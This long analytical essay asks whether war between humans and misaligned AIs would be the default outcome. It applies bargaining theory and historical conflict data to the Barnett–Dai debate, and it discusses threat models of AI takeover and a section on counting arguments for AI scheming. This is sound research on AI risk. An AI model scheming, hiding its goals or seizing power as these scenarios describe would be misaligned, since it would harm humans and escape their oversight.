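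A reader objected that people are only partly misaligned with strangers. Most people care less about a stranger's welfare than their own, but they don't want the stranger to suffer. The reader worried that AIs would care about humans less than humans care about each other.

Barnett also compares what an AI could gain by force with what it could gain lawfully. A capable AI could earn very high wages and spend them on whatever it wanted. A takeover could fail, and even planning one is dangerous, because each new ally makes discovery more likely. He therefore argues that an AI able to take over the world might still do better by working within the law.

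Barnett sees no good reason to expect uncertainty about strength, commitment problems or indivisible goods to cause a war between humans and AIs. This is the weakest part of his case, because testers in 2026 reached inconsistent conclusions about how capable one AI system was, and no court can currently enforce a bargain between humans and an AI. The critic who questioned how much humans could demand from an AI accepted Barnett's view of indivisible goods but doubted his views on uncertainty and commitment problems.

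His comparisons with genetically engineered humans and with human minds copied onto computers are more persuasive. Most people he asked still expected trade even if the engineered humans evolved into a separate, much smarter subspecies.

The comparisons show that people don't think superior power always leads to war. But the answers come from informal conversations, and people may be right to give weight to shared values that the models leave out.

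Barnett also doubts that a single AI or a united group of AIs will be strong enough to take over. He estimates the likelihood from a reference class, or set of similar cases, made up of the distributions of wealth among people, power among nations and revenue among businesses. All three are very unequal, but a single holder rarely has more than about 80% of the total. The distribution of military force within a country would give a different answer, since most governments hold nearly all of it.

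In an exchange with the same critic, Barnett estimated a roughly 5% chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction if transformative AI (AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution) arrives in the 21st century. In an earlier outline, he gave "maybe 10%" for a catastrophic AI takeover within about fifty years, and thought one was perhaps significantly more likely in the very long run.

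Neither figure is a probability of war. A war could end in a settlement with most people alive, and an AI could cause extinction without any sustained fighting. Both estimates are therefore compatible with Barnett's comment in April 2024 that the chance of a war was more than 10%. The critic thought that even a one-in-twenty chance of everyone dying was a lot to accept for faster progress.

### Why might wars seem more common than they are?

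Christopher Blattman, an economist and political scientist at the University of Chicago, argues in the Modern War Institute's *The Five Reasons Wars Happen* that people exaggerate the chance of war because they study the times when peace failed. He compares them to intensive-care doctors who see so many critically ill patients that they forget most people are healthy.

This selection bias also distorts explanations of war. People who look back from a war usually find incompetent leaders, old hatreds, poverty and large supplies of weapons. Blattman points out that all of these are common in places where nobody fights. The same European leaders who failed to prevent a continent-wide war in 1914 had avoided one in the previous fifteen years, during a British-French stand-off in Sudan, Austria's seizure of Bosnia and two wars in the Balkans.

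Blattman writes that for every war, "a thousand others" have been averted through discussion and concession. This is a figure of speech, since nobody has a list of averted wars. Some of the peace he describes was also harsh, as when Russia subjugated Belarus and the weaker side gave way without much fighting.

In *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation* (1996), Fearon and the political scientist David Laitin estimated how often potential ethnic conflicts in Africa turned violent in the 1960s and 1970s. They compared outbreaks of violence with the number of ethnic groups that might have fought each other, and found that about one potential conflict in 2,000 turned violent in a typical year. They concluded that peaceful and even cooperative relations between ethnic groups are far more common than large-scale violence, although journalists and scholars give the opposite impression.

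Researchers often study disputes between countries using the Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)*, a record of every case from 1816 to 2014 in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. *Wars are becoming less frequent* (Gleditsch and Pickering, 2014) examined an earlier version, which contained 1,553 disputes in which a state used force short of war. These were about two-thirds of the total, which implies about 2,300 disputes. Historians of war usually count about 95 wars between states over roughly the same period, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. By this rough calculation, about 4% of disputes became wars.

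But many of these disputes had almost no chance of becoming wars. In May 1997 Canada seized four American fishing boats after talks about salmon quotas broke down. The captains paid a fine and went home, and the data list the seizure as a use of force. Gleditsch and Pickering cite an estimate that about 7% of all disputes between 1945 and 2001 were encounters between coastguards and fishing boats in which the boats' home state had made no demand. The data also list confrontations over the Spratly Islands, a few square kilometres of land in the South China Sea, as twelve disputes, but each world war as only one.

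Wars make up a much larger share of disputes if we leave out those without deaths. Only 313 of the 1,553 disputes involving force had any recorded deaths. Adding the 95 wars gives about 400 deadly disputes, of which 23% were wars.

This second calculation has the opposite problem, because it excludes serious disputes in which nobody died. The University of Alabama's *Do Not Select on Fatal Conflicts!* criticizes researchers who study only disputes with military deaths, because they miss crises as serious as the Berlin Blockade. If we could remove only the trivial disputes, the share that became wars would probably be between 4% and 23%. Most serious disputes would still have ended without a war, as Barnett's argument requires.

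A peaceful end to one dispute can also be a step towards a later war. The University of Alabama's list of serious crises without military deaths includes Germany's annexation of Austria and the crisis over the Sudetenland, both in 1938, the year before the Second World War began. In E-International Relations' *Interview*, Blattman points out that India and Pakistan stayed calm after India accidentally launched a cruise missile at Pakistan in 2022. By 2025 the two countries were in armed conflict.

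Vasquez notes earlier research in which disputes over territory were more likely to lead to war than disputes over policy or over who should govern. A dispute with AIs over land, energy and data centres would resemble a territorial one in some ways, so the average rate of war across all disputes may be too low an estimate for it.

### Is war rare per country, per dispute or per century?

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program's annual update (*UCDP*, 2026) lists 65 conflicts in 2025 that involved at least one state, more than in any other year since the data began in 1946. Thirteen, the most since 1992, counted as wars because they each caused at least 1,000 battle deaths. Eight of the 65 were between states, up from two in 2023 and also a record.

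Organized violence killed around 244,600 people that year, or about 3 in every 100,000 people. *Conflict trends* (Rustad 2026) uses data from the same program and gives a slightly higher total of more than 255,000. The 65 conflicts took place in 35 countries.

These figures can make war look almost unknown or almost constant, depending on the unit:

| Unit | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of states in 2025 | 8 conflicts among 18,528 possible pairs of UN members | 0.04% |
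| Dispute between states since about 1816 | About 95 wars among 2,300 disputes | 4% |
| Deadly dispute between states since about 1816 | About 95 wars among 400 disputes | 23% |
| Country in 2025 | 35 countries with a conflict, compared with 193 UN members | 18% |
| The whole world in 2025 | 13 wars | At least one war was certain |

The rate in the first row is so low because it includes pairs like Bolivia and Nepal, which have almost nothing to fight over. If only 500 pairs had a serious dispute in 2025, the rate among them would be 1.6%, about forty times higher. Fearon and Laitin's figure of one in 2,000 has the same limitation to the extent that it includes groups with no serious quarrel.

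How rare war seems also depends on the period considered. Suppose every pair of rivals fights one five-year war per century. Each pair is at war only 5% of the time, so at a random moment a given pair will usually be at peace, even though every pair fights at some point in the century. Barnett is right that most people at any given time do not live in a war zone, but that doesn't measure how likely two particular rivals are to fight eventually.

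The question about AI concerns a small number of groups, perhaps only two, with a serious dispute that could last for generations. The rate of war in serious disputes is therefore a better guide than the rate across all pairs of states, and it would apply to each new dispute between these groups.

Several of Barnett's readers argued that even a calendar year is a misleading unit, because AIs might think and act much faster than humans. One quoted Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, a book about a society of human minds copied onto computers, where a typical copy might experience a thousand years while a human lives through one. The book suggests that the copies would protect human property only while their civilization remained stable, and that nobody could promise stability over tens of thousands of their years. This is awkward for Barnett because he uses copied minds as a comparison himself.

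Barnett replied that economic growth and larger populations have greatly increased the number of decisions people make each year, apparently without making wars more frequent. He also doubted that AIs would think much faster than humans about important matters. GPT-4 produced text more slowly than GPT-3.5, but people preferred it because its answers were better. He guessed that AIs would end up making the most complex decisions at speeds within a factor of ten to a hundred of humans'.

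As another reader pointed out, his historical evidence is weak here because past growth never made anyone's experience ten times faster. Two language models from 2022 and 2023 are also weak evidence about much more advanced systems. And if AIs thought a hundred times faster than humans, a century of their politics could fit into one calendar year.

### Are wars becoming less common?

Barnett assumes that war was more common in 1500 than it is now. The long-run evidence supports him, but the trend is a poor predictor of how common war is in any particular year.

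A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum fitted a trend to the share of the world's population that died in conflicts each year from 1400 to 2000. The share fell by nearly half per century on average, to about a fiftieth of its starting level by the end of the period. But the trend explained only 8.45% of the variation between years on a logarithmic scale. These numbers imply that the share in a typical year was about forty times higher or lower than the trend predicts. With a few enormous wars and many quiet years, a decline of half per century can easily be missed.

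The number of wars between states shows a similar pattern. Gleditsch and Pickering fitted a straight line to the yearly number of wars, in response to a claim by the economic historians Mark Harrison and Nikolaus Wolf that wars were becoming more frequent. The line sloped slightly downwards, but it explained only 2% of the variation and the slope could have been due to chance. A simple curve explained 14.5%. A more detailed curve showed wars becoming more common until the second half of the nineteenth century, then less common, with another small peak around the 1960s. Gleditsch and Pickering recorded no wars between states from 2004 to 2010.

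Their data ended there, and the number of conflicts between states can change quickly. Uppsala counted eight in 2025. That figure is not directly comparable with theirs because it includes conflicts too small to count as wars, but it also includes the war between Russia and Ukraine, which killed at least 94,700 people that year.

The statisticians Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb warned in 2016 that we can infer little about the risk of a very large war from several calm decades, because the largest wars are rare and cause a large share of all war deaths. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller found in 2019 that seventy years without such a war is not statistically surprising, since earlier centuries had long peaceful periods too. This limits what we can learn from the record about war with AI, because the war people fear would be very large.

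### What keeps the peace among humans?

Dai credited empathy and altruism with part of the present peace. If AIs lacked them, the human record would make peace look more likely than it is. Barnett objected that people also had empathy in 1500. Empathy alone therefore cannot explain why war has become less common since. But Dai later clarified that people without empathy would have fought more wars in both periods.

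The two claims are compatible. Suppose a group of states fought 20 wars in the sixteenth century but would have fought 40 without empathy, and that today they fight 5 but would fight 10 without it. Something other than empathy caused the decline, but empathy still halves the number of wars in each period. Barnett's objection therefore does not answer Dai's clarified claim, although Dai offered no evidence of how many wars empathy prevents.

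Barnett suggested several other reasons for the decline. People are richer and have more to lose. Long-distance trade has made war more expensive. Populations are older, and old people are less violent. Women can vote, and they may be less likely to support aggressive politicians. He had little confidence in any of these reasons and said he was very uncertain why the present is so peaceful. If values did change, he thought economic growth and globalization were probably the cause.

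Only some of these explanations could apply to AIs. A wealthy AI would have a lot to lose, and trade could restrain it as long as humans had something worth buying. But AIs don't grow old as people do, and women's suffrage wouldn't change an AI's preferences.

Another explanation is that people now value their lives more highly. One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum notes that the inflation-adjusted amount the US government will spend to prevent one death rose from $3.3 million in 1980 to $11.4 million. Frederick the Great stayed in power after Prussia lost around a tenth of its population in the Seven Years' War, which would be hard to imagine in a modern democracy. The writer admits that this explanation would not have predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Chris Blattman on War and Centralized Power (Ep. 149)*, host Tyler Cowen raises the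 related possibility that countries with only one child per family are less willing to fight.

If war is rare because people fear death, AIs could be more dangerous than humans. An AI that can restore its lost copies from a backup would not suffer a loss like that of a family whose only child dies. It would still lose computers and power stations in a war, but it might recover from those losses more easily.

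Fearon and Laitin argue that formal and informal institutions keep a quarrel between two individuals from turning into a fight between their ethnic groups. In some places, each group punishes its own offenders, so the other group has no need to retaliate. In others, people are careful not to start a quarrel because everyone knows it would spread quickly.

AIs could adopt similar arrangements, such as penalizing any AI that defrauded a human. They would need to identify the offender and have a reason to act against it. This kind of explanation is more encouraging than one based on empathy, because people can design institutions for AIs even if they don't know how to give them human feelings.

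Barnett also concluded from Dai's argument that if changes in human nature made the world more peaceful, human nature must be quite easy to change. Humans may then be more like AIs than Dai assumed, since training data shape what AIs value. Dai agreed that human values might change easily, but found this frightening and wanted a solution to both problems.

### Is human history the right comparison for AI?

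Humans and AIs have never fought a war, so any estimate has to draw on other cases. Barnett defends using social science models, arguing that they are the best-tested ones available and that the main alternative is speculation.

The bargaining model explains when two sides should settle, and its logic applies to AIs as well as to states. But it does not predict how often the conditions for a settlement hold. That estimate comes from history, where both sides were always human. Someone can therefore accept everything Barnett says about the model and still doubt that wars with AIs would be as rare as wars between states.

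One of Barnett's readers asked whether his view could account for the European conquest of Africa and the Americas. Another added that Spain conquered much of the Americas while quarrelling with England, so AIs would not need to be united to take what humans own.

Barnett replied that colonial conquests were wars between independent societies with separate legal systems and little shared history, whereas AIs would develop inside human institutions and inherit many of their laws. He also thought that colonizing Africa had probably not been very profitable for Europeans, and that trade would have served them better. He added that his view allows for wars when one side is irrational, unwilling to compromise or mistaken about its chances of winning.

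Shared institutions are a real difference, but they offer limited protection. In Dai's example of communist revolutions, landlords lost their property to people who had shared their country, language and legal system. The point about profits may even count against Barnett, because if Europeans conquered Africa although trade would have been better for them, the availability of a better deal did not prevent the conquest.

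The sociologist Michael Mann reached a related conclusion in *On Wars* (2023). He found that rulers and a few advisers make almost all decisions to go to war, and that they seldom calculate carefully or get what they wanted. He made exceptions for wars of self-defence and for great powers attacking small ones. If more rational AIs avoided the careless wars, attacks by the strong on the weak might remain. The bargaining model implies that the weak should usually give in before they are attacked, as Belarus did.

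Other readers argued that the way humans treat farm animals suggests what a powerful group might do to a weaker one with different needs. Barnett answered that animals cannot sign contracts, share our laws or coordinate with us. He argued that if power alone decided how a group is treated, people would regularly take the property of retired people and small nations.

Humans would be more like retired people than farm animals in their ability to make agreements. But retired people can vote, have younger relatives who care about them, and belong to a group that nearly everyone expects to join. AIs that expected to become obsolete would have a similar reason to protect humans only if they thought newer AIs would treat obsolete AIs and humans alike.

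Another writer on the forum supports Barnett's side and argues that different species, and different groups of humans, often compete for the same things but usually cooperate, avoid or ignore each other. The writer sees no reason to expect a different pattern with AI. This comparison leaves out how quickly the balance of power between humans and AI could change, whereas most species adapt to each other over many generations.

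Barnett takes the objection about fast change more seriously than most others. One reader argued that misaligned AIs with a large advantage might expect to lose it soon, perhaps because humans would learn to build aligned AIs, and would therefore have to use it quickly. Negotiating the transfer of a great deal of power in a short time is also hard. If AIs could own property but not vote, and acquired more than 95% of all capital within a few years, governments might take it from them. Giving AIs political power in proportion to their wealth would mean abandoning the principle of one person, one vote.

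Barnett agreed that this was a problem and called the other arguments for a sudden, violent takeover significantly weaker. He was somewhat more optimistic that existing institutions could adapt, and thought AIs could campaign for their rights instead of fighting for them. He also accepted that revolutions are a reasonable reference class, which is partly why he did not put the probability of a takeover close to zero.

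In the same discussion, Barnett suggested that humans could give AIs legal rights to reduce their reasons to revolt. The reader asked whether this was a prediction or a recommendation, and he said it was both. Courts, contracts and the right to own property helped keep many human disputes peaceful, and AIs currently have none of these protections. The low rates of war among humans are therefore a better guide to a future in which humans give AIs legal rights than to one in which they don't.

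## Do many routes to war make war the default?

Dai called war a possible default because many models of war predict it, and these are more realistic than the simplest model, which predicts a settlement. Part of Barnett's reply was that war has been fairly rare in history. Whether these claims conflict depends on what "default" means.

### Four meanings of "default"

To call war the default could mean any of the following:

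1. War is more likely than not.
2. War will happen if nobody takes steps to prevent it.
3. A typical realistic model predicts war.
4. We should assume war until someone gives a good reason to expect peace.

One of these claims can easily be true while another is false. A bath will overflow if nobody turns off the taps, but most baths don't overflow, because somebody nearly always does. And the claim about what we should assume concerns only who has to argue for their view, not how likely war is.

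Dai's original sentence is mainly about models, since Dai argues from the fact that many departures from the simplest model "do predict war". The later comment about guarantees is closer to a claim about what happens if nobody intervenes, because it describes what to expect if humans and AIs have no arrangement both can trust.

Barnett also used "default" in more than one way. He was talking about probability when he contrasted a default outcome with one that has more than a 10% chance. But he had already written that economic models rarely predict war "as the default state of affairs", which is a claim about models.

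Dai and Barnett seem to contradict each other about models, but both could be right if many models allow war under some conditions and few make it the usual result. Their vague statements about the probability of war are compatible. They may also agree that peace depends partly on what people do, since Dai wanted a trustworthy guarantee and Barnett wanted legal rights for AIs.

They disagree most clearly about what to assume at the start. Barnett thought that anyone who rejects the economic models should engage with the research behind them instead of inventing a new model for AIs. Dai saw no strong reason to defer to research that had not settled what causes wars among humans.

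### Bostrom's "default outcome"

The word "default" was already used in writing about AI risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* has a chapter called "Is the default outcome doom?", and readers have reported his answer differently. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, reconstructed the central thesis as the claim that existential catastrophe is "a plausible *default* outcome" of a rapid growth in machine intelligence. Quillette (2024) summarized the claim as "The default outcome is (very likely) doom". Barnett insisted on the same difference between "plausible" and "very likely" in his reply to Dai.

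The order of the book suggests that by "default" Bostrom mainly meant what happens if nobody intervenes. After describing the danger, he turns to the "control problem", or how to keep a superintelligent AI from doing harm. He would have little reason to discuss methods of control if he thought doom would follow whatever people did.

Bostrom's argument doesn't support Dai's, however, because it concerns a different situation. In Betz's reconstruction, the AI can take control of all the resources on Earth, including humans. An AI that strong has little need to bargain, and it might take over without sustained fighting. Catastrophe could therefore be the default in Bostrom's case even if war is not.

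### Dai's inference, step by step

Dai's argument is only a sentence long, but we can fill it out as follows:

1. The simplest bargaining model predicts that two sides will settle.
2. Real conflicts depart from this model in many ways.
3. Many of these departures predict war.
4. Therefore, a typical realistic model predicts war.
5. Therefore, war is the default among consequentialist agents.
6. Humans and AIs are similar enough to consequentialist agents for this to apply to them.

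Steps 1 and 2 are correct. The trouble starts with step 3, where "predict war" can mean that war is certain, likely or only possible. In the earlier example of a preventive war, where the AIs' chance of winning was about to rise from 20% to 90%, war was certain. In the first example of a hidden cost of war, the chance of war was 20%. In the version of the trading game where peace and attack are both stable, the model does not determine which will happen. Someone could say all three models predict war, but they give very different reasons to expect one.

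A general result about private information has the same limitation. Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, looked for conclusions that hold whatever procedure two states use to negotiate, as long as either can reject a deal and fight. They relied on the revelation principle, a theorem that any outcome of any procedure is also the outcome of a simple procedure in which each side reports its private information and has no reason to lie. So if no simple procedure of this kind can guarantee peace, no procedure can.

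Their findings fit the earlier examples with a mediator. If only the costs of war are private, some procedures always keep the peace, though they generally have to give a state the same share on average whether its costs are low or high. If strength is private and the costs of war are low, every procedure leaves some risk of war. That risk could be 1% or 40%, so even a result that covers every possible negotiation does not show that war is likely.

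Step 3 also leaves out departures that make peace more likely. One is risk aversion, which widens the bargaining range, and another may be uncertainty that both sides share. *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset*, a paper in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, theorizes that states are more cautious on average when a war's outcome is harder to predict. One reason, according to Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* (2017), is that if several states are powerful, any of them could join a war and change its course, so nobody can count on victory.

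A war between humans and AIs might be equally unpredictable, especially if several governments and groups of AIs could take part. If AI strength is as hard to judge as Goldstein argues, the uncertainty could make peace more likely, provided that both sides recognize how little they know.

Step 6 is uncertain because, as Dai says, empathy partly restrains humans. That restraint may not help much, since either side can start a war alone. Humans who would never attack out of greed might still attack out of fear, and the AIs might have no empathy.

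### How much weight should each model get?

Even if every model in a list predicted some wars, we could not get from the list to a probability without knowing how often each model applies. Suppose there are four kinds of dispute, each with a known chance of war. The next table compares two invented worlds in which these disputes are more or less common:

| Kind of dispute | Chance that it leads to war | Share of disputes in world A | Share of disputes in world B |
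|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the simplest model | 0% | 60% | 10% |
| Private information | 10% | 25% | 20% |
| Large power shift | 40% | 10% | 30% |
| Large first-strike advantage | 80% | 5% | 40% |
| **All disputes** | | **10.5%** | **46%** |

Three of the four models predict some wars in both worlds, but war is more than four times as likely in world B. Step 4 of the argument compares the number of models, which is the same in both worlds, while the probability in step 5 depends on the shares, which differ between them.

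The number of models is also a poor guide to how likely war is. The simplest model already explains peace, so theorists have mostly built further models to explain why wars happen. They would have done so even if wars were very rare, just as investigators write long reports on plane crashes although nearly all flights land safely.

The political scientist Cullen Hendrix points out that attention is uneven even among wars. Only 29 wars between states from 1816 to 2007 killed more than 20,000 combatants, and he would bet that people have written far more about the two world wars than about all the others combined. He also warns that some popular explanations fit the wars they were made for but imply that there should have been far more wars than there were. For example, if ancient hatreds were enough to cause ethnic and religious violence, there would be much more of it.

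The number of routes to war depends on how we group them. Clifton lists six ways rational agents can end up in a conflict that harms them all, including two that few others list separately: settling into a bad equilibrium when a better one is available, and fearing that the other side would punish cooperation. Fearon reduced the main explanations to two. Powell treated indivisible stakes as a commitment problem, and the political scientist Erik Gartzke has argued that most commitment problems are really problems of uncertainty. We could therefore count six routes or only one or two, but regrouping them would not change the chance of war.

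It also isn't always clear what a given departure implies. Fey and Ramsay compare the research on uncertainty and war to a collection of "theoretical anecdotes", because a small change in the rules of bargaining can reverse a model's conclusion. For example, a standard model in which the sides take turns making offers predicts some risk of war when one side has private information. When two other researchers allowed a side to attack in the same period it makes an offer, the model had an equilibrium with no war.

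### A parallel in the debate about scheming

Researchers have had a similar dispute about whether AIs will scheme, meaning hide their real goals to gain power. The post *counting arguments in ai safety* describes how a counting argument works: if there are many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. The counting argument for scheming is that a schemer could have almost any goal, whereas an AI that isn't scheming must have harmless ones, so there are more possible schemers and training is more likely to produce one.

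Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, rejected this reasoning. They compared it to arguing that AI systems should fail on data they were not trained on because, of the possible systems that fit the training data, far more would fail on new data than succeed. Yet systems often do well on new data. Someone who still took the risk of scheming seriously agreed that the strictest version of the original argument is very weak, because it treats every possible goal as equally likely.

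Another reader replied that systems do well on new data partly because researchers found ways to make them do so, and that before then it would have been reasonable to expect failure. This reply treats the default as what happens if nobody intervenes, which also supports Dai's argument. Humans have developed ways to settle many of their disputes, such as courts and inspections, but they have not yet developed similar arrangements with AIs. War could therefore be the default until such arrangements exist, even if it is unlikely afterward.

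Dai's inference is also stronger than simple counting in one respect, because each model of war describes a process that could cause a war, while a possible goal is only a possibility. If we have evidence that such a process is at work between humans and AIs, as with rapid shifts in power, the model gives us a reason to worry regardless of how many other models there are.

### Can theory tell which crises will end in war?

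If we could use models to identify which crises lead to war, we could check whether a dispute with AIs looked like one of them. Gartzke argued in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that identifying these crises is usually impossible when both sides are rational. The error term is the part of a statistical model that covers whatever the known causes don't explain.

Suppose B buys new missiles that make it more willing to fight. If A knows about them, it will offer B more, so the missiles change the terms of the settlement but do not cause a war. If A doesn't know about them, it has to guess the least that B will accept. Even if A is rational, it will sometimes guess too high and sometimes too low, and only the second mistake leads to war. Researchers who know no more than A cannot predict which mistake it will make in a given case. Gartzke compares A to an archer who aims as well as experience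 allows but still misses for reasons that differ from shot to shot.

He concluded that theories of war are better at predicting peace than war. They can identify pairs of states that have no serious quarrel or lack the means to fight, which covers most pairs. But when a crisis meets all the conditions for war, whether it ends in fighting is as hard to explain as the result of a coin toss.

This worsens the selection bias that Blattman described. A historical war that followed from private information, or an invented one like Dai's, shows that war can start this way, but not how often the same conditions end in a settlement.

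Gartzke's argument does not cover sides that make the same mistake repeatedly. If humans always overestimated their strength, an observer who knew this could predict wars better than they could. Dai suspected that humans might be wildly wrong about a war with AIs. If so, theory might be more useful for predicting such a war.

### An error about a 50% chance of war

Gartzke also gave a numerical example in which the chance of war seemed to be exactly 50%. Two states, A and B, dispute $100 and are equally likely to win a war. War would cost A $20. B's cost is private and equally likely to be anything from zero to some maximum, C. Gartzke calculated that A would demand the most that an average B would accept. Half of all possible Bs have lower costs than the average, so they would reject this demand and fight.

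The calculation was wrong. Coletta and Gartzke (2003), in *Testing War in the Error Term*, explained that A must also consider its own cost of war, so it demands $10 less than in the original example. The best demand is 40 + *C*/2 dollars, and the chance of war is 1/2 − 10/*C*:

| B's maximum cost of war | A's demand | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $65 | 30% |
| $40 | $60 | 25% |
| $25 | $52.50 | 10% |
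| $20 | $50 | 0% |

If war costs A some amount *a* less than *C*, instead of $20, the chance of war is 1/2 − *a*/(2*C*). When B's maximum cost, *C*, is $50 and war costs A only $1, the chance is 49%. An AI that could fight almost for free would therefore be more dangerous than one with a lot to lose, but in this example the chance of war never exceeds half. It can exceed half if B's costs are distributed differently, as in the earlier case where A accepted a 93% risk of war.

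Coletta and Gartzke concluded that researchers cannot measure these costs well enough to know how many wars the model predicts. Measuring them for AIs would be harder still. The model therefore supports neither Dai's claim that war is more likely than not nor Barnett's claim that it is less likely than not.

### Are commitment problems rare?

Gartzke's argument is about private information. He thought commitment problems, which Dai considered the more likely cause of war with AIs, were seldom important. If two states fight because one is growing stronger, they must eventually stop, and by then something must have solved the commitment problem. He argued that fully informed states could foresee that ending and agree to it without fighting. If war could end only in one side's complete defeat, the losses would be so great that states would avoid it in all but extreme cases.

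This argument is incomplete, because a war can make possible an agreement that was impossible earlier. Before the war, a rising side can only promise not to demand more later. If the war destroys its army or factories, it no longer has the strength to make those demands. In Powell's models, the declining side fights for this reason, even though both sides know everything about each other.

Gartzke is right that such a war must go far enough to end the threat, and the prospect of heavy losses does discourage war. But humans might be able to defeat AIs completely by shutting down their data centres, and they could lose little by doing so if they acted early. Gartzke also wrote that he was only asserting that wars of this kind are rare. He noted that commitment problems seem to matter more in civil wars, which a conflict between humans and AIs in the same country would resemble.

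### Does needing a trigger make war unlikely?

Barnett emphasizes that war requires something specific to go wrong, and Hendrix makes the same point about wars in general. Whether this makes war unlikely depends on how many things can go wrong, how often they do, and how long the two sides must keep avoiding them.

Suppose there are five possible triggers, meaning five departures that could each be strong enough to produce war. If each has a 10% chance of occurring and they are independent, the chance of avoiding all five is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59, so the chance of war is 41%. These numbers are only illustrations, since nobody knows the real ones. The result also depends on how the triggers are related:

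| Relationship between the five triggers | Chance of war if each has a 10% chance | Chance of war if each has a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| They always occur together | 10% | 20% |
| They are independent | 41% | 67% |
| No two ever occur together | 50% | 100% |

War can therefore be more likely than not even though each trigger is unlikely. But it can also be as unlikely as any single trigger, so we can't tell whether war is the default just from knowing that there are five triggers.

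The triggers for a war with AIs would probably be correlated, because fast progress in AI could shift power suddenly, make AI strength harder to judge and leave too little time to build institutions. Suppose there is a 20% chance that progress is fast, and each of five triggers has a 40% chance of occurring if it is fast and a 2.5% chance if it is slow. Each trigger still has a 10% chance overall. If the triggers are independent of each other at a given pace, the chance of at least one is 28%, compared with 41% if they were fully independent. The 28% is an average of a 92% chance of war if progress is fast and a 12% chance if it is slow, weighted by how likely each pace is.

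Some triggers might instead become more likely as others become less likely. Clifton warns that AIs that are better at binding themselves could be more likely to lock in incompatible demands, and that being able to make more credible threats could encourage them to threaten more often. If triggers tend not to occur together, the overall chance of war is higher than if they were independent.

The calculation also leaves out departures that are too weak to cause war alone but can cause it together. Suppose the bargaining range is 0.25 wide. The two sides can still settle if together they overestimate their chances of winning by 0.15, or if keeping the peace would cost them 0.12 in weapons. If both problems occur at once, they use up 0.27 and no settlement is left.

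### Repeated crises and changing risks

A small yearly risk can also become a large one over time. If the chance of war is 2% every year, the chance of at least one war in 35 years is 51% (1 − 0.98^35). War would be unlikely in any given year but more likely than not within a generation, so Dai and Barnett could both be right if they had different periods in mind. Similarly, if each serious crisis carried a 10% risk of war, the chance of at least one war would reach 52% after seven crises.

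These totals assume that the yearly risk never changes. If it starts at 2% and then falls by a tenth every year, perhaps because humans and AIs develop courts and inspections, the total chance of war is only about 18%, no matter how long they coexist. The yearly risk could also rise if AIs came to depend less on humans.

We may also be unsure what the yearly risk is. Suppose it is equally likely to be 4% or zero. The average risk in the first year is still 2%, but the chance of war within 35 years is 38%, compared with 51% if we knew the yearly risk was 2%. Each peaceful year would also be slight evidence that the risk is zero. After ten such years, the chance that the risk is 4% would fall from 50% to 40%.

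Finally, the bargaining model may apply to humans and AIs only for a short time. If after five years AIs became too powerful to need a bargain, a 2% yearly risk of war would total about 10% over that period. War would then be unlikely, but that would not make humans safe.

### Published estimates

There are few estimates of the probability of war itself. Barnett thought a war in which human irrationality played a part was plausible, by which he meant a chance of "more than 10%", but he did not define war or say what period his estimate covered. Goldstein defines war and calls it "relatively likely" and the chance of it "significant", but these words could describe a probability of 15% or 60%.

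He also cites a survey by Grace and colleagues of AI researchers who had published in leading venues. The median respondent gave a chance of 10% or more that AI would cause a disaster on the scale of extinction. This is not an estimate of the chance of war either, because it includes disasters without any fighting and leaves out wars that most people would survive.

### What would make war "more likely than not"?

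A 10% probability of war means odds of one to nine, so raising it to 50% takes evidence that is nine times as likely if war is coming as if it is not. Much of the evidence about AI is far weaker. Suppose AI strength would be hard to measure in 90% of futures that lead to war and in 60% of those that do not. Learning that it is hard to measure would then raise the probability of war from 10% to only about 14%.

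Better evidence would show how often the conditions for war hold. The model of preventive war predicts war with certainty if the power shift is large enough, humans recognize it in time, and nothing short of war can stop it or make a settlement safe. If these three conditions were independent, we would have to be about 80% confident of each to put the chance of a preventive war above half. Other routes would add to the chance of war. At present we do not know how quickly progress in AI changes the AIs' chance of winning.

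A record of small agreements between humans and AIs would also help. If the two sides repeatedly failed to keep deals that both preferred to conflict, even with little at stake, we would have reason to expect larger deals to fail. If they kept their agreements for years while the AIs grew stronger, there would be less reason to fear a commitment problem. Forecasters could test a method on human crises that they had not used to develop it. If the test showed that disputes with similar power shifts usually ended in war, it would support Dai much more strongly than another model would.

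The essay *unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes two prominent writers on AI risk for presenting no theory that data could show to be false. Dai's claim has a similar weakness if it is only true "in some sense". Bargaining models are easier to test because they predict that war becomes more likely under specific conditions, such as a rapid power shift that nobody can control. But critics cannot reasonably demand direct evidence of how often humans and AIs go to war, since that would require wars to have happened already. The same lack of evidence prevents critics from showing that such a war is unlikely.

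### Why a 10% risk can matter

Many decisions depend on how much a measure would reduce the risk of war and what it would cost, rather than on whether war is more likely than not. Suppose a war would destroy a quarter of everything at stake, and better inspections would cut its probability from 10% to 5%. This would save 1.25% of the total on average, so the inspections would be worth having if they cost less than that. A measure that cut the probability from 60% to 55% would save the same amount.

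Knowing what would happen if nobody intervened is therefore often more useful. If the chance of war were 60% without preparation and 5% with it, preparation would be extremely valuable, even though war would be unlikely once people had prepared.

A 10% chance that AIs would start a war could be a bad reason for humans to attack first, because attacking could make war nearly certain. Mistaking "default" for "more likely than not" could also lead a government to start a war that neither side wanted. In the version of the trading game where lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side does better by attacking if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to attack.
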